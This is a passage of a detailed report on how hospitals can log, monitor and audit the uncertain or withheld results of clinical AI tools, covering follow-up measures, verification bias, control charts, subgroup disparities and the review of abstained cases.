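The European Union's AI Act imposes general duties relevant to uncertain results. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk AI system must enable the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, which includes helping them stay aware of automation bias and letting them disregard an output. Under Article 26, the organisation must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

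None of these articles specifically mentions outputs that withhold a result, and none sets a deadline for acting on them. A hospital can still cite Article 13 when asking a supplier what each non-answer code means.

The duties do not apply yet. The new starting dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The later date is meant for AI in products already covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices. But the Act separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a hospital should ask its supplier which date applies.

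In the United States, the FDA reviews medical devices and their labelling, while hospitals decide which doctor answers an alert. Canvas Dx has to come with labelling that explains its indeterminate results. A language model that a hospital has set up may have no labelling, and the hospital would then have to write definitions of the model's uncertain outputs.

England's National Health Service has two clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a documented argument that the risks are acceptable. The standards set out a process for finding hazards, so the team itself has to enter "staff read an uncertain result as negative" in the log.

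The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers governance, staff training, local monitoring and the reporting of AI safety events. If staff misread a tool's abstention, the hospital could report that as a safety event even if the patient was not harmed.

The AMA guide deals more directly with daily work. It advises doctors to find out who is responsible for reviewing a tool's outputs and acting on them, and what clinical oversight the tool needs to be used safely. For radiology alerts, it recommends documenting which systems receive them, how those systems set priorities and who follows up. None of the guide's five areas of evaluation includes a question about what happens when the tool abstains, but a buyer can ask the vendor the same questions about an "uncertain" result.

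## How can a service check that uncertain cases are followed up?

A written protocol does not guarantee follow-up, and experience with other tests suggests that many uncertain results will not be followed up. A close comparison is a stool test for bowel cancer that the laboratory cannot process. *Unsatisfactory Fecal Immunochemical Tests for Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2024) covers 56,980 people in an American health system who completed a stool test. The laboratory could not process 10.2% of the samples, mostly because the specimen was inadequate or the label incomplete. Only 41% of the people affected completed another test within 15 months.

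Even clear results can go without follow-up. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program*, 69.2% of 279 patients with a positive result from an AI eye-screening tool saw a specialist within 90 days. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* cites a review in which 20% to 61% of test results for discharged patients had no follow-up. It also describes a child discharged by a team that did not know a urine culture was pending. The culture was positive, and the child came back several days later with sepsis and needed intensive care.

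### Five measures

A service can monitor its uncertain cases with five percentages.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Uncertain cases with a disposition | All uncertain cases past their deadline | Ignores whether the decision was sound |
| Closed on time | Uncertain cases with a disposition before the deadline | All uncertain cases past their deadline | Ignores how late the others were |
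| Treated as negative | Uncertain cases recorded as negative, or closed, without an independent assessment | All uncertain cases past their deadline, or a random sample of them | Depends on what doctors write down |
| Disease found later | Patients diagnosed after they left | Uncertain patients who left without the diagnosis | Misses disease that nobody tested for or that another hospital found |
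| Abstention rate | Cases on which the tool abstained | All cases the tool should have assessed | Ignores what happened to the patients |

The on-time rate should be calculated from all uncertain cases, including those still open. Suppose the example emergency department has 186 uncertain cases in a month, and its doctors close 150 on time, close 16 late and leave 20 open. The on-time rate is 150/186, or 81%. An auditor who divides by closed cases only will get 90%, because that calculation leaves out the 20 patients whom nobody dealt with. The list of uncertain cases should also come from the tool's own records, because a case missing from the worklist would also be missing from an audit based on it.

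An overall average can also hide long delays in some departments. At the hospital that missed the urine culture, inpatient staff took an average of 8.4 days to mark a result as done, but department averages ranged from 0.4 to 44 days.

American insurers already have a measure of this type for mammograms. NCQA, which sets quality measures for health plans, defines it in *Follow-Up After Abnormal Mammogram Assessment (FMA-E)* as the share of inconclusive or high-risk mammograms that receive appropriate follow-up within 90 days. The measure specifies what counts as appropriate. A high-risk result requires a biopsy, according to the 2026 guide *Follow-Up After Abnormal Mammogram Assessment (FMA-E)* from Amida Care, a New York health plan. A hospital could copy this structure, but it should report uncertain and positive results separately, since a combined percentage could hide poor follow-up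 of either.

The protocol's ban on "test ordered" as a disposition also matters when checking follow-up. *Barriers to Timely Colonoscopy Completion Following Abnormal Fecal Immunochemical Test Results* followed 728 patients with an abnormal stool test. Doctors referred 65% of them to a specialist, but only 36% had a colonoscopy within six months. A service that closed each case at referral would have reported a follow-up rate nearly twice the share of patients who had a colonoscopy in that time.

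### What the log must contain

All five measures depend on a log with a record for every run of the tool. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format called MedLog, which the team tried out in hospitals in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. A MedLog record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model, the user, the patient, the inputs, internal artifacts such as confidence scores, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. To audit abstentions, a hospital needs at least the following:

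| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Input, with times | Was the clotting test in the record when the tool ran? |
| Model and prompt version | Did abstentions change after an update? |
| Raw output | Did the model abstain, or did the software fail? |
| Displayed message | Did the screen show the abstention? |
| Who opened it, and when | Did it reach the responsible doctor? |
| Disposition, author and time | Who decided what, and was it on time? |
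| Later outcome | Did the patient have the disease? |

The service should record the model's raw output separately from the message shown on screen. If the model returned "uncertain" but the screen showed a blank, engineers need to fix the fault. If the screen showed the right message but nobody opened the result, as with the evening doctor who treated the man with the swollen calf, the department has to change its routine. A record that someone opened the result does not prove that they read it.

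MedLog can store links to the clinical record instead of copies, to limit the sensitive data in the log. Each link has to lead to the record as it stood when the tool ran. Otherwise, a blood test that arrived an hour later could make the tool's abstention look unreasonable.

MedLog creates a record when a run starts, so failed runs are recorded too. It can also save storage by keeping detailed records for only a sample of runs. A hospital should still keep a basic record of every abstention, because auditors can't find an ignored case that isn't in the log.

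The log should also include positive and negative results, since a tool may give a definite answer when it should abstain. One of the MedLog trials monitored an intensive care tool in Bern that predicts circulatory failure. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory test was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors tend to order tests when they are worried, and the model had partly learned to use recent testing as a sign of danger, so it gave reassuring scores when information was missing. The developers had anticipated this problem, but their earlier evaluation found only a minor effect because it excluded periods with missing measurements.

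### Finding cases that nobody acted on

An auditor can find ignored cases by matching the tool's outputs to later actions in the medical record. For pulmonary embolism, a program could list every patient with an uncertain result and remove those who had a disposition, a completed scan or treatment for a clot before the deadline. A person would then read the remaining records.

*A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results* (Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues, 2024) reports on similar searches, called e-triggers, at 11 medical centres for American veterans. The searches flagged 1,286 of 5,130 (25%) abnormal results that could indicate bowel cancer and 2,436 of 7,314 (33%) that could indicate lung cancer. The paper calls these results "potentially missed", because nobody read the records to confirm that there had been no follow-up.

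Matching can also credit the tool with an action it didn't prompt. In Bern, clinicians ordered a blood lactate test within four hours of 74% of the alarms for circulatory failure, but they also ordered one in 60% of randomly chosen comparison periods. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that even the 14-point difference may not be due to the tool, because doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. An emergency department could compare its rate of clotting tests after an abstention with the rate for similar patients while the tool was running silently.

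A lack of response does not always mean neglect either. In the Vietnamese trial, which monitored patients with tetanus, an alert counted in the log as "handled" if a clinician interacted with it and "ignored" if not. Clinicians ignored more alerts in the most severe cases, perhaps because the patient's condition was already obvious. Someone with clinical training therefore has to read at least a sample of the cases.

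### Expert review of the decisions

A trial in Kenya shows how a panel can do this. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool checked their notes during the consultation and displayed advice with a green, yellow or red signal, where red meant a critical concern.

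An independent panel of six experienced family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their decisions clinically justified in only 28.4%.

These figures imply that many departures from the advice had no good reason. The officers departed from it at least partly in 805 cases, and the panel found 284 decisions justified, so at least 521 departures were unjustified. However, some officers may have had good reasons that they did not record in the notes. It is also unclear how much harm resulted. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

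A red alert names a problem and offers advice that a reviewer can compare with what the clinician did. Because an abstention offers no advice, the 19.5% figure has no equivalent for uncertain results. Reviewers can still ask the panel's last question, whether the decision was justified by what the clinician knew at the time. For an uncertain result, they would check whether the doctor assessed the patient independently and whether the disposition was reasonable. The proportion of justified decisions could be higher or lower than in Kenya.

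The trial's method for judging treatment failures is also worth copying. Two physicians assessed each event separately, without knowing whether the clinical officer had used the tool, and a third decided when they disagreed. Reviewers of uncertain cases should also judge the decision before they learn the outcome, because a discharge looks worse to someone who knows that the patient had an embolism. If two doctors each spend ten minutes on every case, reviewing 30 cases a month will take ten hours of their combined time.

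### Disease that nobody looks for

Expert reviewers can't count missed disease in patients who were never tested for it. Judging a tool or service only on the patients doctors chose to test leads to an error called verification bias.

In the 1,000-patient example, 20 of the 155 patients with an uncertain result have the disease. Suppose doctors investigate 55 of them, find 14 cases, and send the other 100 home, including six with the disease. If two of the six later return to the same hospital, the service will record two missed cases. If none return, it will record zero and appear safer, although doctors missed the same six patients.

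Hospital data can make this error hard to notice. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) describes datasets that count untested patients as not having the disease. Treatment adds another bias. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmission. If staff give extra care to the patients it identifies, some will avoid readmission, and the correct predictions for those patients will look wrong.

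A service can follow up a random sample of the patients who went home without a definitive test. Random selection matters because patients who return, or whom doctors remember, will not represent the rest.

Finding no missed disease in a sample does not rule it out among other patients. If the true rate of missed disease is 2%, the chance that all 150 patients in a sample are free of it is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. A sample of 150 with no missed disease is therefore still compatible with a rate of about 2%. The rule of three gives the same upper 95% limit by dividing 3 by the number of patients. If no missed disease were found, a sample of 300 would lower the limit to 1%, and a sample of 600 would lower it to 0.5%.

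Whether 2% is acceptable depends on the disease and the number of patients. The hypothetical department sends home about 120 patients a month who had an uncertain result and no definitive test, so 2% would mean two or three missed embolisms a month. The estimate is still rough if some patients in the sample do have the disease. For example, three cases in 150 give a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 5.7%.

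A hospital can follow up 150 people who feel well by telephoning them after a fixed period, asking about new symptoms and diagnoses, and checking hospital and death records. Giving them CT scans would be hard to justify. In the Kenyan trial, researchers called patients three and 14 days after their visit and lost contact with only 90 of 9,702. However, those patients had agreed to take part, and the trial excluded people who could not be contacted. Two weeks may also be too short for blood clots, since studies of clots often follow patients for three months. Calls will miss clots that cause no symptoms, and some clots may form after the visit.

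The service should not count patients it cannot reach as healthy, since some of them may be in hospital or dead. If it reaches only 120 of the 150 patients and finds no disease, the upper limit rises to 2.5%, and this assumes that the other 30 are similar to those reached.

### Is a change in the abstention rate real?

The abstention rate is the easiest of the five measures to monitor because it requires no follow-up, but ongoing checks on medical AI seem uncommon. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

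A control chart plots the abstention rate over time, with limits that the rate would rarely cross by chance alone. The invented department sees 280 patients a week and has an average abstention rate of 15.5%. The standard deviation of its weekly rate is √(0.155 × 0.845 / 280), or about 2.2 percentage points. The limits are usually set three standard deviations below and above the average, which here means 9.0% and 22.0%. If nothing has changed, about three weeks in 1,000 will fall outside them.

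Suppose the supplier updates the model and the rate in the following week is 20%. That is within the weekly limits, so one week is not enough to show a change. If the rate over four weeks is also 20%, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the upper limit for 1,120 patients is 18.7%. These limits assume that patients are independent of each other and that the mix of patients stays the same. A winter wave of chest infections, for example, could raise the rate with no fault in the tool, so the department should first check the chart against several months of ordinary variation.

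Another type of chart, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), adds up small deviations over time and can detect a slow drift sooner, but it can give a false warning when numbers are small. In Bern, a CUSUM chart of the difference in the tool's accuracy between male and female patients briefly crossed its warning line in February 2026. Noori and colleagues think the spike probably reflected small groups within the 18-day periods. Only 64 of the 212 patients were female.

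A control chart can show that the rate has changed, but not why. Dolin and colleagues recommend testing separately for a change in the data and for a drop in performance. To check whether a model update caused the change, the department can run the old and new versions on the same stored records. If the new version abstains more often, the update is responsible. If the two versions abstain equally often, the department should look for a change in its patients or notes.

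A stable rate can hide a change as well. Suppose the old and new versions each abstain on 62 of 400 stored records, but only 40 of those records are the same. The rate is 15.5% both times, yet for 44 patients one version would abstain and the other would not. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, so the hospital should also run the old version twice on the same records and check how often its results differ.

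A fall in the abstention rate deserves as much attention as a rise. Nobody is likely to complain about a fall, because it reduces the doctors' workload, but the model may have started giving answers in cases where it should abstain.

### Comparing groups of patients

Good overall figures can hide poor results for some patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) compared accuracy across groups when models answered only the cases they were most confident about. They used five datasets of images and text, including chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy usually gained less than the others.

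In one test, a model judged how pairs of sentences were related. When it answered every case, its accuracy was 65% for the worst group and 77% for the next worst. When it answered only the half it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 75% and 95%, and the gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. In a test on photographs of faces, abstaining more often lowered accuracy in the worst group.

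Abstention removes only a model's low-confidence mistakes. The X-ray test illustrates how a model can also make mistakes with high confidence. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be wrong, with high confidence, about patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom nobody has diagnosed or treated. A low abstention rate in a group of patients therefore does not prove that the tool works well for them.

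*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (Lechuga López, 2026) reports a similar problem in intensive care data. Models were often uncertain about correct predictions and confident about wrong ones, particularly for conditions that were rare in the data. Common summary measures could hide this.

Developers can reduce these gaps. Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy in every group if they trained the model to be about equally accurate for each. Developers need to know each patient's group to train a model this way. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) instead changes the abstention rule so that the model also withholds predictions at high risk of being unfair. In a test on predicting people's income, a rule based on uncertainty alone left groups' false negative rates up to 40 percentage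 points apart. The new rule halved that gap but improved overall performance slightly less. Neither result shows how these methods would perform in a hospital.

Some groups may instead get too many abstentions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that if a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, abstention can widen disparities. Those patients then depend more on human follow-up, which may also be worse for them. In the stool-test study, the odds of an unusable sample were 46% higher for Black patients. *Delivering Guideline-Concordant Care for Patients With High-Risk HPV and Normal Cytologic Findings* examined a different in-between result, a positive HPV test with a normal smear. Only 43.7% of patients had their next test on time, and timely testing was less likely for Black patients and those insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low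 incomes.

A service should therefore compare abstention rates, on-time closure and missed disease between groups. Grouping patients by age, sex, ethnicity and language may not be enough. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined models that predict the course of Alzheimer's disease and give a range meant to contain the true value a set share of the time. The ranges met that target overall but fell short for the highest-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 comparisons, mostly in groups defined by clinical risk rather than demographics. Equipment can also matter. *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (2021) found that the choice of uncertainty measure affected racial groups and types of scanner differently, even when overall performance looked similar.

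Comparing by time of day is also useful. In New York, Noori and colleagues monitored a model that predicts missed appointments. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients with evening appointments would miss them, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the overall figures barely reflected the error.

Small numbers are a constant difficulty when comparing groups. *HealMed* (2026) tested how often models refused to answer medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, or about 16 times in total. Fourteen of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, including about eight in 400 Zulu replies (2%). The newer GPT-5.4 refused about twice in 3,600 replies, too few to compare languages.

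Verification bias can also differ between groups. Suppose a hospital sends home 100 patients from each of two groups, and six in each have the disease. If three of the six in the first group later get the right test but only one in the second does, the records will show three missed cases in the first group and one in the second, so the group with worse access to testing will look safer. Following up a random sample from each group avoids this, but it takes time. A group that makes up a tenth of the invented department's patients would supply about 12 eligible cases a month, so collecting 150 would take just over a year.

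### Does checking improve follow-up?

Measuring follow-up does not seem to improve it much by itself. Zubkoff and colleagues gave the veterans' medical centres their e-trigger results, along with six months of coaching and a list of possible improvements. Follow-up of test results suggesting bowel cancer changed by −0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to 5.3), and follow-up of those suggesting lung cancer by 0.4 points (−5.2 to 5.9). Ten of the 11 centres chose to improve patients' access to their own results, and none chose to give clinicians more time to review results.

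*Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer* reports a similar trial in 40 general practices. After 12 months, 76.0% of patients in the practices that had quality-improvement support had received the recommended follow-up, compared with 70.0% in the other practices. The estimated effect of the support was 2.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to 7.9.

If an audit finds many open cases, automating the next step is probably a better first response than another reminder to staff. In the stool-test study, people who received their kit by post were more likely to return an unusable sample, but their odds of completing another test were nearly twice as high. *Faulty Samples Frustrate FIT Screening for Colorectal Cancer*, a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research, attributes the higher odds to the automatic mailing of a repeat kit. The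 study did not randomise people, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

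## What can review of abstained cases reveal, and can it reduce abstention?

A follow-up audit shows whether doctors dealt with each uncertain case. Reviewing the same cases can show why the tool abstained, and a hospital can fix some of those causes, such as blood results stored where the tool cannot read them. But abstention can also fall because the tool guesses more often, so a lower rate is an improvement only if the new answers are accurate.

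### How to review the cases

A hospital could carry out the review in seven steps:

1. Draw a random sample of abstained cases from a fixed period, and a similar number of cases that the tool answered.
2. Restore each record to its state when the tool ran, and remove the tool's output and any reason it gave.
3. Mix the two groups, so that reviewers do not know which cases led to an abstention.
4. Have two clinicians code each case separately, using written definitions.
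5. Measure how often they agree, and ask a third person to settle the differences.
6. Reveal the outputs and compare the groups by cause, patient group, hospital site, document type and wording.
7. Test each suspected cause by changing it in a copy of the record and running the tool again.

The coders first need to decide whether the record supports an answer. They can use the definition Machcha and colleagues gave their annotators, in which abstention is appropriate if a clinician would defer, ask for more information or order tests, and inappropriate if a clinician could reasonably answer with high confidence. The coders can then mark every problem they find, whichever group it comes from.

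Reviewing all 155 abstentions from the 1,000-patient example, plus 155 answered cases, would take two people about 103 hours combined if each spent ten minutes on every case. Reviewing a sample of 60 from each group would take 40 hours. If 40% of the 60 sampled abstentions involved missing data, the margin of error on that share would be about 12 percentage points.

Hiding the output matters because reviewers may agree with it just because they have seen it. In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked two experts to assess language models' answers about drugs that can injure the liver. Both experts agreed with all 15 abstentions they saw. But they also accepted most of the 24 low-risk answers that models had given without supplied evidence, and one expert thought the model should have abstained on only two of them. The experts may have been right every time, but they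 saw the answers before judging, so the study cannot show how much the answers influenced them.

### Why the answered cases matter

A feature common among abstained cases may be just as common among the rest. In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) studied an early abstaining model that used cancer pathology reports to identify where each cancer had started. For each of three cancers, they compared 320 reports on which the model abstained with 320 it classified correctly.

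| Word in the report | Cancer | Abstained | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lymph" | Breast | 55% | 72% |
| "metast-" | Breast | 53% | 47% |
| "metast-" | Lung | 65% | 40% |
| "metast-" | Prostate | 53% | 31% |

The word "lymph" appeared in more than half of the abstained breast cancer reports, but it was even more common in the reports that the model got right. Reviewing only the abstained reports could therefore wrongly suggest that lymph nodes caused the abstentions. Metastasis, the spread of cancer to other parts of the body, is a more plausible cause for lung and prostate cancer, because a report may describe a tumour far from where the disease began. For breast cancer, the difference could be due to chance.

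A clear difference in word counts does not prove that a word caused the abstention. The researchers also used LIME, which estimates how much each word pushes a model towards or away from a decision. When LIME picked out "metast-" in an abstained breast cancer report, the word favoured abstention 71% of the time, compared with only 31% in lung reports and 36% in prostate reports. So although the word was more common in abstained lung and prostate reports, it usually pushed the model towards giving an answer.

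The study compared abstentions only with correctly classified reports, so it cannot show how abstentions differ from mistakes. A random sample of answered cases will include some errors, which may be the most useful cases in the review because they can show where the tool should have abstained.

The hospital should not match abstained and answered cases on anything it wants to investigate. If it pairs every abstained case with an answered case from the same site, the review cannot show that one site has more abstentions. Abstention rates did differ by site in the pathology study. When identifying tumour type, the model abstained on 39% of reports from Louisiana and Kentucky, which had supplied its training data, and on 47% of those from Utah and New Jersey.

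Making many comparisons will also produce some false leads. If reviewers check 40 patterns at the usual 5% significance level, they can expect about two to look significant by chance. Dhaubhadel and colleagues tested 24 word-cancer pairs and made their threshold 24 times stricter to allow for this.

### Measuring agreement

Two coders will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Suppose two coders sort the 155 abstentions into five causes and agree on 124 (80%). If both use the causes in the proportions given in the next table, they would agree on about 26% by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26), or 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement.

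Kappa can be misleading when nearly every case gets the same code. In the liver study, one expert judged all 24 low-risk ratings reasonable and the other judged 22 reasonable. They agreed on 91.7% of the ratings, but the agreement expected by chance is also 91.7%, so kappa is zero. Shi and colleagues therefore used a second measure, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is about 0.91 for the same counts. A hospital should report the counts as well as any summary figure.

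Low agreement can also show that the definitions need work. When the two experts judged six answers that rated a drug as high-risk, one thought only one answer was too alarming and the other thought all six were. Coding more cases would not resolve that kind of disagreement, because the experts would first have to agree on how much warning is too much.

### Matching causes to remedies

Suppose the reviewers find these main causes for the 155 abstentions:

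| Main cause | Cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 62 | Improve data entry, or run the tool once the result arrives |
| Conflicting evidence | 31 | Correct mistaken documents; send genuine disagreements to a clinician |
| Outside the tool's scope | 23 | Identify these patients before the tool runs |
| Ambiguous question | 24 | Rewrite the question and test it again |
| Unexplained | 15 | Keep human review and investigate the model |

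In 40 of the 62 cases with missing data, staff might have recorded the test result in a scanned letter that the tool cannot read, and in the other 22 they might not have done the test. Better data entry could help only with the 40. If the tool then answered all of them, abstentions would fall from 155 to 115, and the abstention rate from 15.5% to 11.5%.

Removing the 23 out-of-scope patients would also lower the rate, to 132 of 977 (13.5%). But none of those patients would get an answer, and staff would still need to know that the tool had not checked them.

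The question "Does this patient have a pulmonary embolism?" may be ambiguous if the notes describe one that doctors treated three years ago. Adding "now" could fix this, but new wording can also affect other cases. In *CLEAR* (2026), for example, GPT-5.2 abstained about half as often when the option read "I don't know" instead of "none of the above". The hospital therefore needs to test the new question on every kind of case.

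For the 15 unexplained cases, it helps to know whether the reviewers could reach a diagnosis. If they could not, the patient is probably hard to diagnose and needs a clinician or a further test. If they could, the model has a weakness. A more accurate model may not fix it. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that more accurate models were not necessarily better at abstaining, although the models it tested are now old.

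Zikos and colleagues propose that if a model is still uncertain when the data are complete, and its explanation is stable, the tool should attribute the uncertainty to biological variation and advise against more tests. This rule could prevent pointless testing, but applying it automatically seems risky because a stable explanation can still be wrong.

### When fewer abstentions mean more errors

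Suppose five of the 40 patients with recovered data have the disease, in line with the 12.9% rate among all uncertain cases. If the tool correctly classifies all 40, the abstention rate falls to 11.5% and doctors save 40 reviews, or nearly seven hours. If it classifies all 40 as negative, the abstention rate falls by the same amount and 35 of the 40 results are correct, but the tool now misses 15 patients with the disease instead of 10.

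With the earlier weights of 50 for a missed case and 1 for a review, those five missed cases total 250, and the saved reviews are worth 40. Doctors would have missed some of the five as well. But even if they missed 30%, leaving the 40 cases with them would have totaled only 115, with 75 for missed cases and 40 for reviews.

The main danger of a target such as "abstention below 10% by December" is that a supplier could meet it quickly by moving a threshold, and the abstention rate alone would not show the harm. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model withheld 18 of 1,000 predictions, and 12 of the 18 were wrong. Forcing it to answer every time would have reduced abstention to zero but added 12 wrong answers and only six right ones.

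Ko, Kline and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on a larger scale in *Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools*. They used ratings of videos of 1,031 children to test programs that classify autism. One program was 81.6% accurate on the children it classified when it could abstain on up to 50% of cases, but 71.8% accurate when the limit was 10%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 children, assuming that the program abstained as often as each limit allowed.

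| Limit on abstention | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 408 | 92 |
| 30% | 700 | 534 | 166 |
| 10% | 900 | 646 | 254 |

Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% adds 400 answers, of which 238 (about 60%) are right. That is little better than calling every child autistic, which would have been right for 57% of the children in the study. The trade-off may be worse in practice, because Ko and colleagues chose the thresholds and measured their accuracy on the same children. However, the videos were deliberately varied in quality, so a clinic with better recordings might lose less accuracy.

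Giving a model more of the record can have a similar effect. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions about patients for which the right answer is always "insufficient information". When four language models saw only the patient's last visit, they wrongly gave a definite answer to 1% to 12% of the questions. When they saw the full record, they did so for 9% to 30%. The extra text did not contain the missing fact, but it may have given the models more material to guess from. A hospital that tries to reduce abstention by supplying more documents should therefore also test the model on cases that remain unanswerable with those documents.

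### The liver-injury audit

The study by Shi and colleagues shows that abstention can depend strongly on the evidence and instructions a model receives. They asked five language models (Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-35B) about the risk of liver injury from 47 drugs. Each model assessed every drug three times from memory and three times using only a packet of titles and abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. For 38 of the drugs, the packet contained no direct evidence of liver injury.

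On those 38 drugs, the models abstained 5% to 33% of the time when answering from memory, and 100% of the time when given the packet. But the packet's instructions required them to abstain or answer "uncertain" whenever it contained no direct evidence, and the prompt stated how many direct records there were. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the 100% measures how well the models followed this rule. It does not show that they could recognise missing evidence for themselves.

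The researchers then searched PubMed again and found direct evidence for five of the 38 drugs. The packet had therefore covered only nine of the 14 drugs with direct evidence in titles and abstracts. The models had abstained on the other five because the original search was incomplete, and a hospital's review should look for fixable causes like this. The researchers did not rerun the models with the missing papers, so nobody knows whether the answers would have been good.

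When the packet contained direct evidence, no model abstained. Four models placed the drug in a definite risk category (low, moderate or high) at least 89% of the time. Qwen did so only 26% of the time and otherwise chose "uncertain". The study did not count "uncertain" as an abstention, but a doctor reading that answer would not have learned how risky the drug was. When abstentions fall, a hospital should check whether the same uncertainty is being recorded in another field.

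In a later test, the researchers gave DeepSeek and Qwen extra information on 32 drugs, and both models completely stopped abstaining. This is weak evidence that better information leads to better answers, because the extra information came from the reference labels used to mark the responses. The test does show that the models could stop abstaining when the prompt gave them grounds to answer. Even with the labels, only 26% of Qwen's answers about drugs labelled as harmful met a stricter standard that required a rating of moderate or high risk.

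A better test would give the models the newly found papers on the five drugs and hide the reference labels. Five drugs are too few for a firm result, but the same design could work with a larger set.

The packet did reduce one worrying kind of answer, confident low-risk ratings for drugs that the reference databases list as harmful to the liver. All five models sometimes gave such ratings from memory. With the packet, four models never did and the fifth did once. Some of the ratings from memory may have been defensible, since the experts considered most of the low-risk ratings they reviewed reasonable. One expert objected to the tone of an answer that gave the blood-pressure drug aliskiren a reasonable low rating but also a risk score of zero, with high confidence.

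### Can a tool identify its own source of uncertainty?

A tool that gives the right reason for abstaining could save reviewers a lot of work, but Ling and colleagues found that models' stated reasons were unreliable. A stated reason is therefore only a hypothesis, which reviewers can test by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the tool then answers.

Methods designed to separate different causes do better but still make mistakes. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) tests a method that distinguishes conflicting evidence from insufficient evidence when checking general factual claims. When it was right to abstain, the method labelled 14.3% of the conflicts as insufficient evidence and 18.7% of the insufficient cases as conflicts. If a medical tool had similar error rates, staff who relied on its reasons would try the wrong remedy in roughly one in six of these cases, such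 as waiting for a test when the problem is that two reports disagree.

*Scene graph-guided uncertainty decomposition improves confidence calibration in surgical visual question answering* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about images from surgical videos. It gives separate uncertainty scores for the objects in the image, the relations between them and the scene as a whole. If any score is too high, the system withholds the answer and is supposed to report the largest source of uncertainty.

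In the paper's example, the question is whether the scissors are blocking the view of the bile duct. The scores are 0.536 for objects, 0.612 for relations and 0.648 for the scene. The system reports that the relation is uncertain, but by its own rule it should have named the scene. The three scores also match the averages for all wrong answers in the test to three decimal places, so the example may be an illustration rather than a real case.

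It is also doubtful that the scores measure what their names suggest. No surgeon labelled the causes of uncertainty in the training data. The developers trained the object and relation scores on the confidence of earlier stages of the system, and the scene score on the system's lack of confidence in the final answer. A high scene score may therefore reflect only low confidence in the final answer.

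One way to check would be to corrupt a single part of the image description and see whether the score for that part rises. Song and colleagues removed objects and mislabelled relations, and accuracy fell from 63.6% to 60.2% when 30% of the relation labels were wrong. But they reported only overall performance, so it is unclear whether the relation score rose.

A quotation from the record is easier to check than a score, and systems that extract facts from clinical notes have moved towards providing quotations. By 2023, researchers had tested simple statistical models that extracted diagnoses and left doubtful notes for people to read. For depression, the models abstained on anything from 0% to 97% of notes, depending on the penalties the researchers assigned to errors and abstentions. *Show Your Work* also lets a language model abstain, by answering "unclear", when it reads the entry criteria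 for clinical trials. Otherwise, the model has to quote the text that supports its answer, and a second model discards any answer that its quotation does not support. A person can check a quotation in seconds, but the quotation will not reveal contrary evidence elsewhere in the document.

*Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* tested whether a model could identify medicines that patients might stop taking. Stated confidence was less useful in this study, and letting the model abstain improved its accuracy only slightly. The model's confidence never fell below 54%, even when it was wrong, so a cut-off of 50% would not have withheld any answers.

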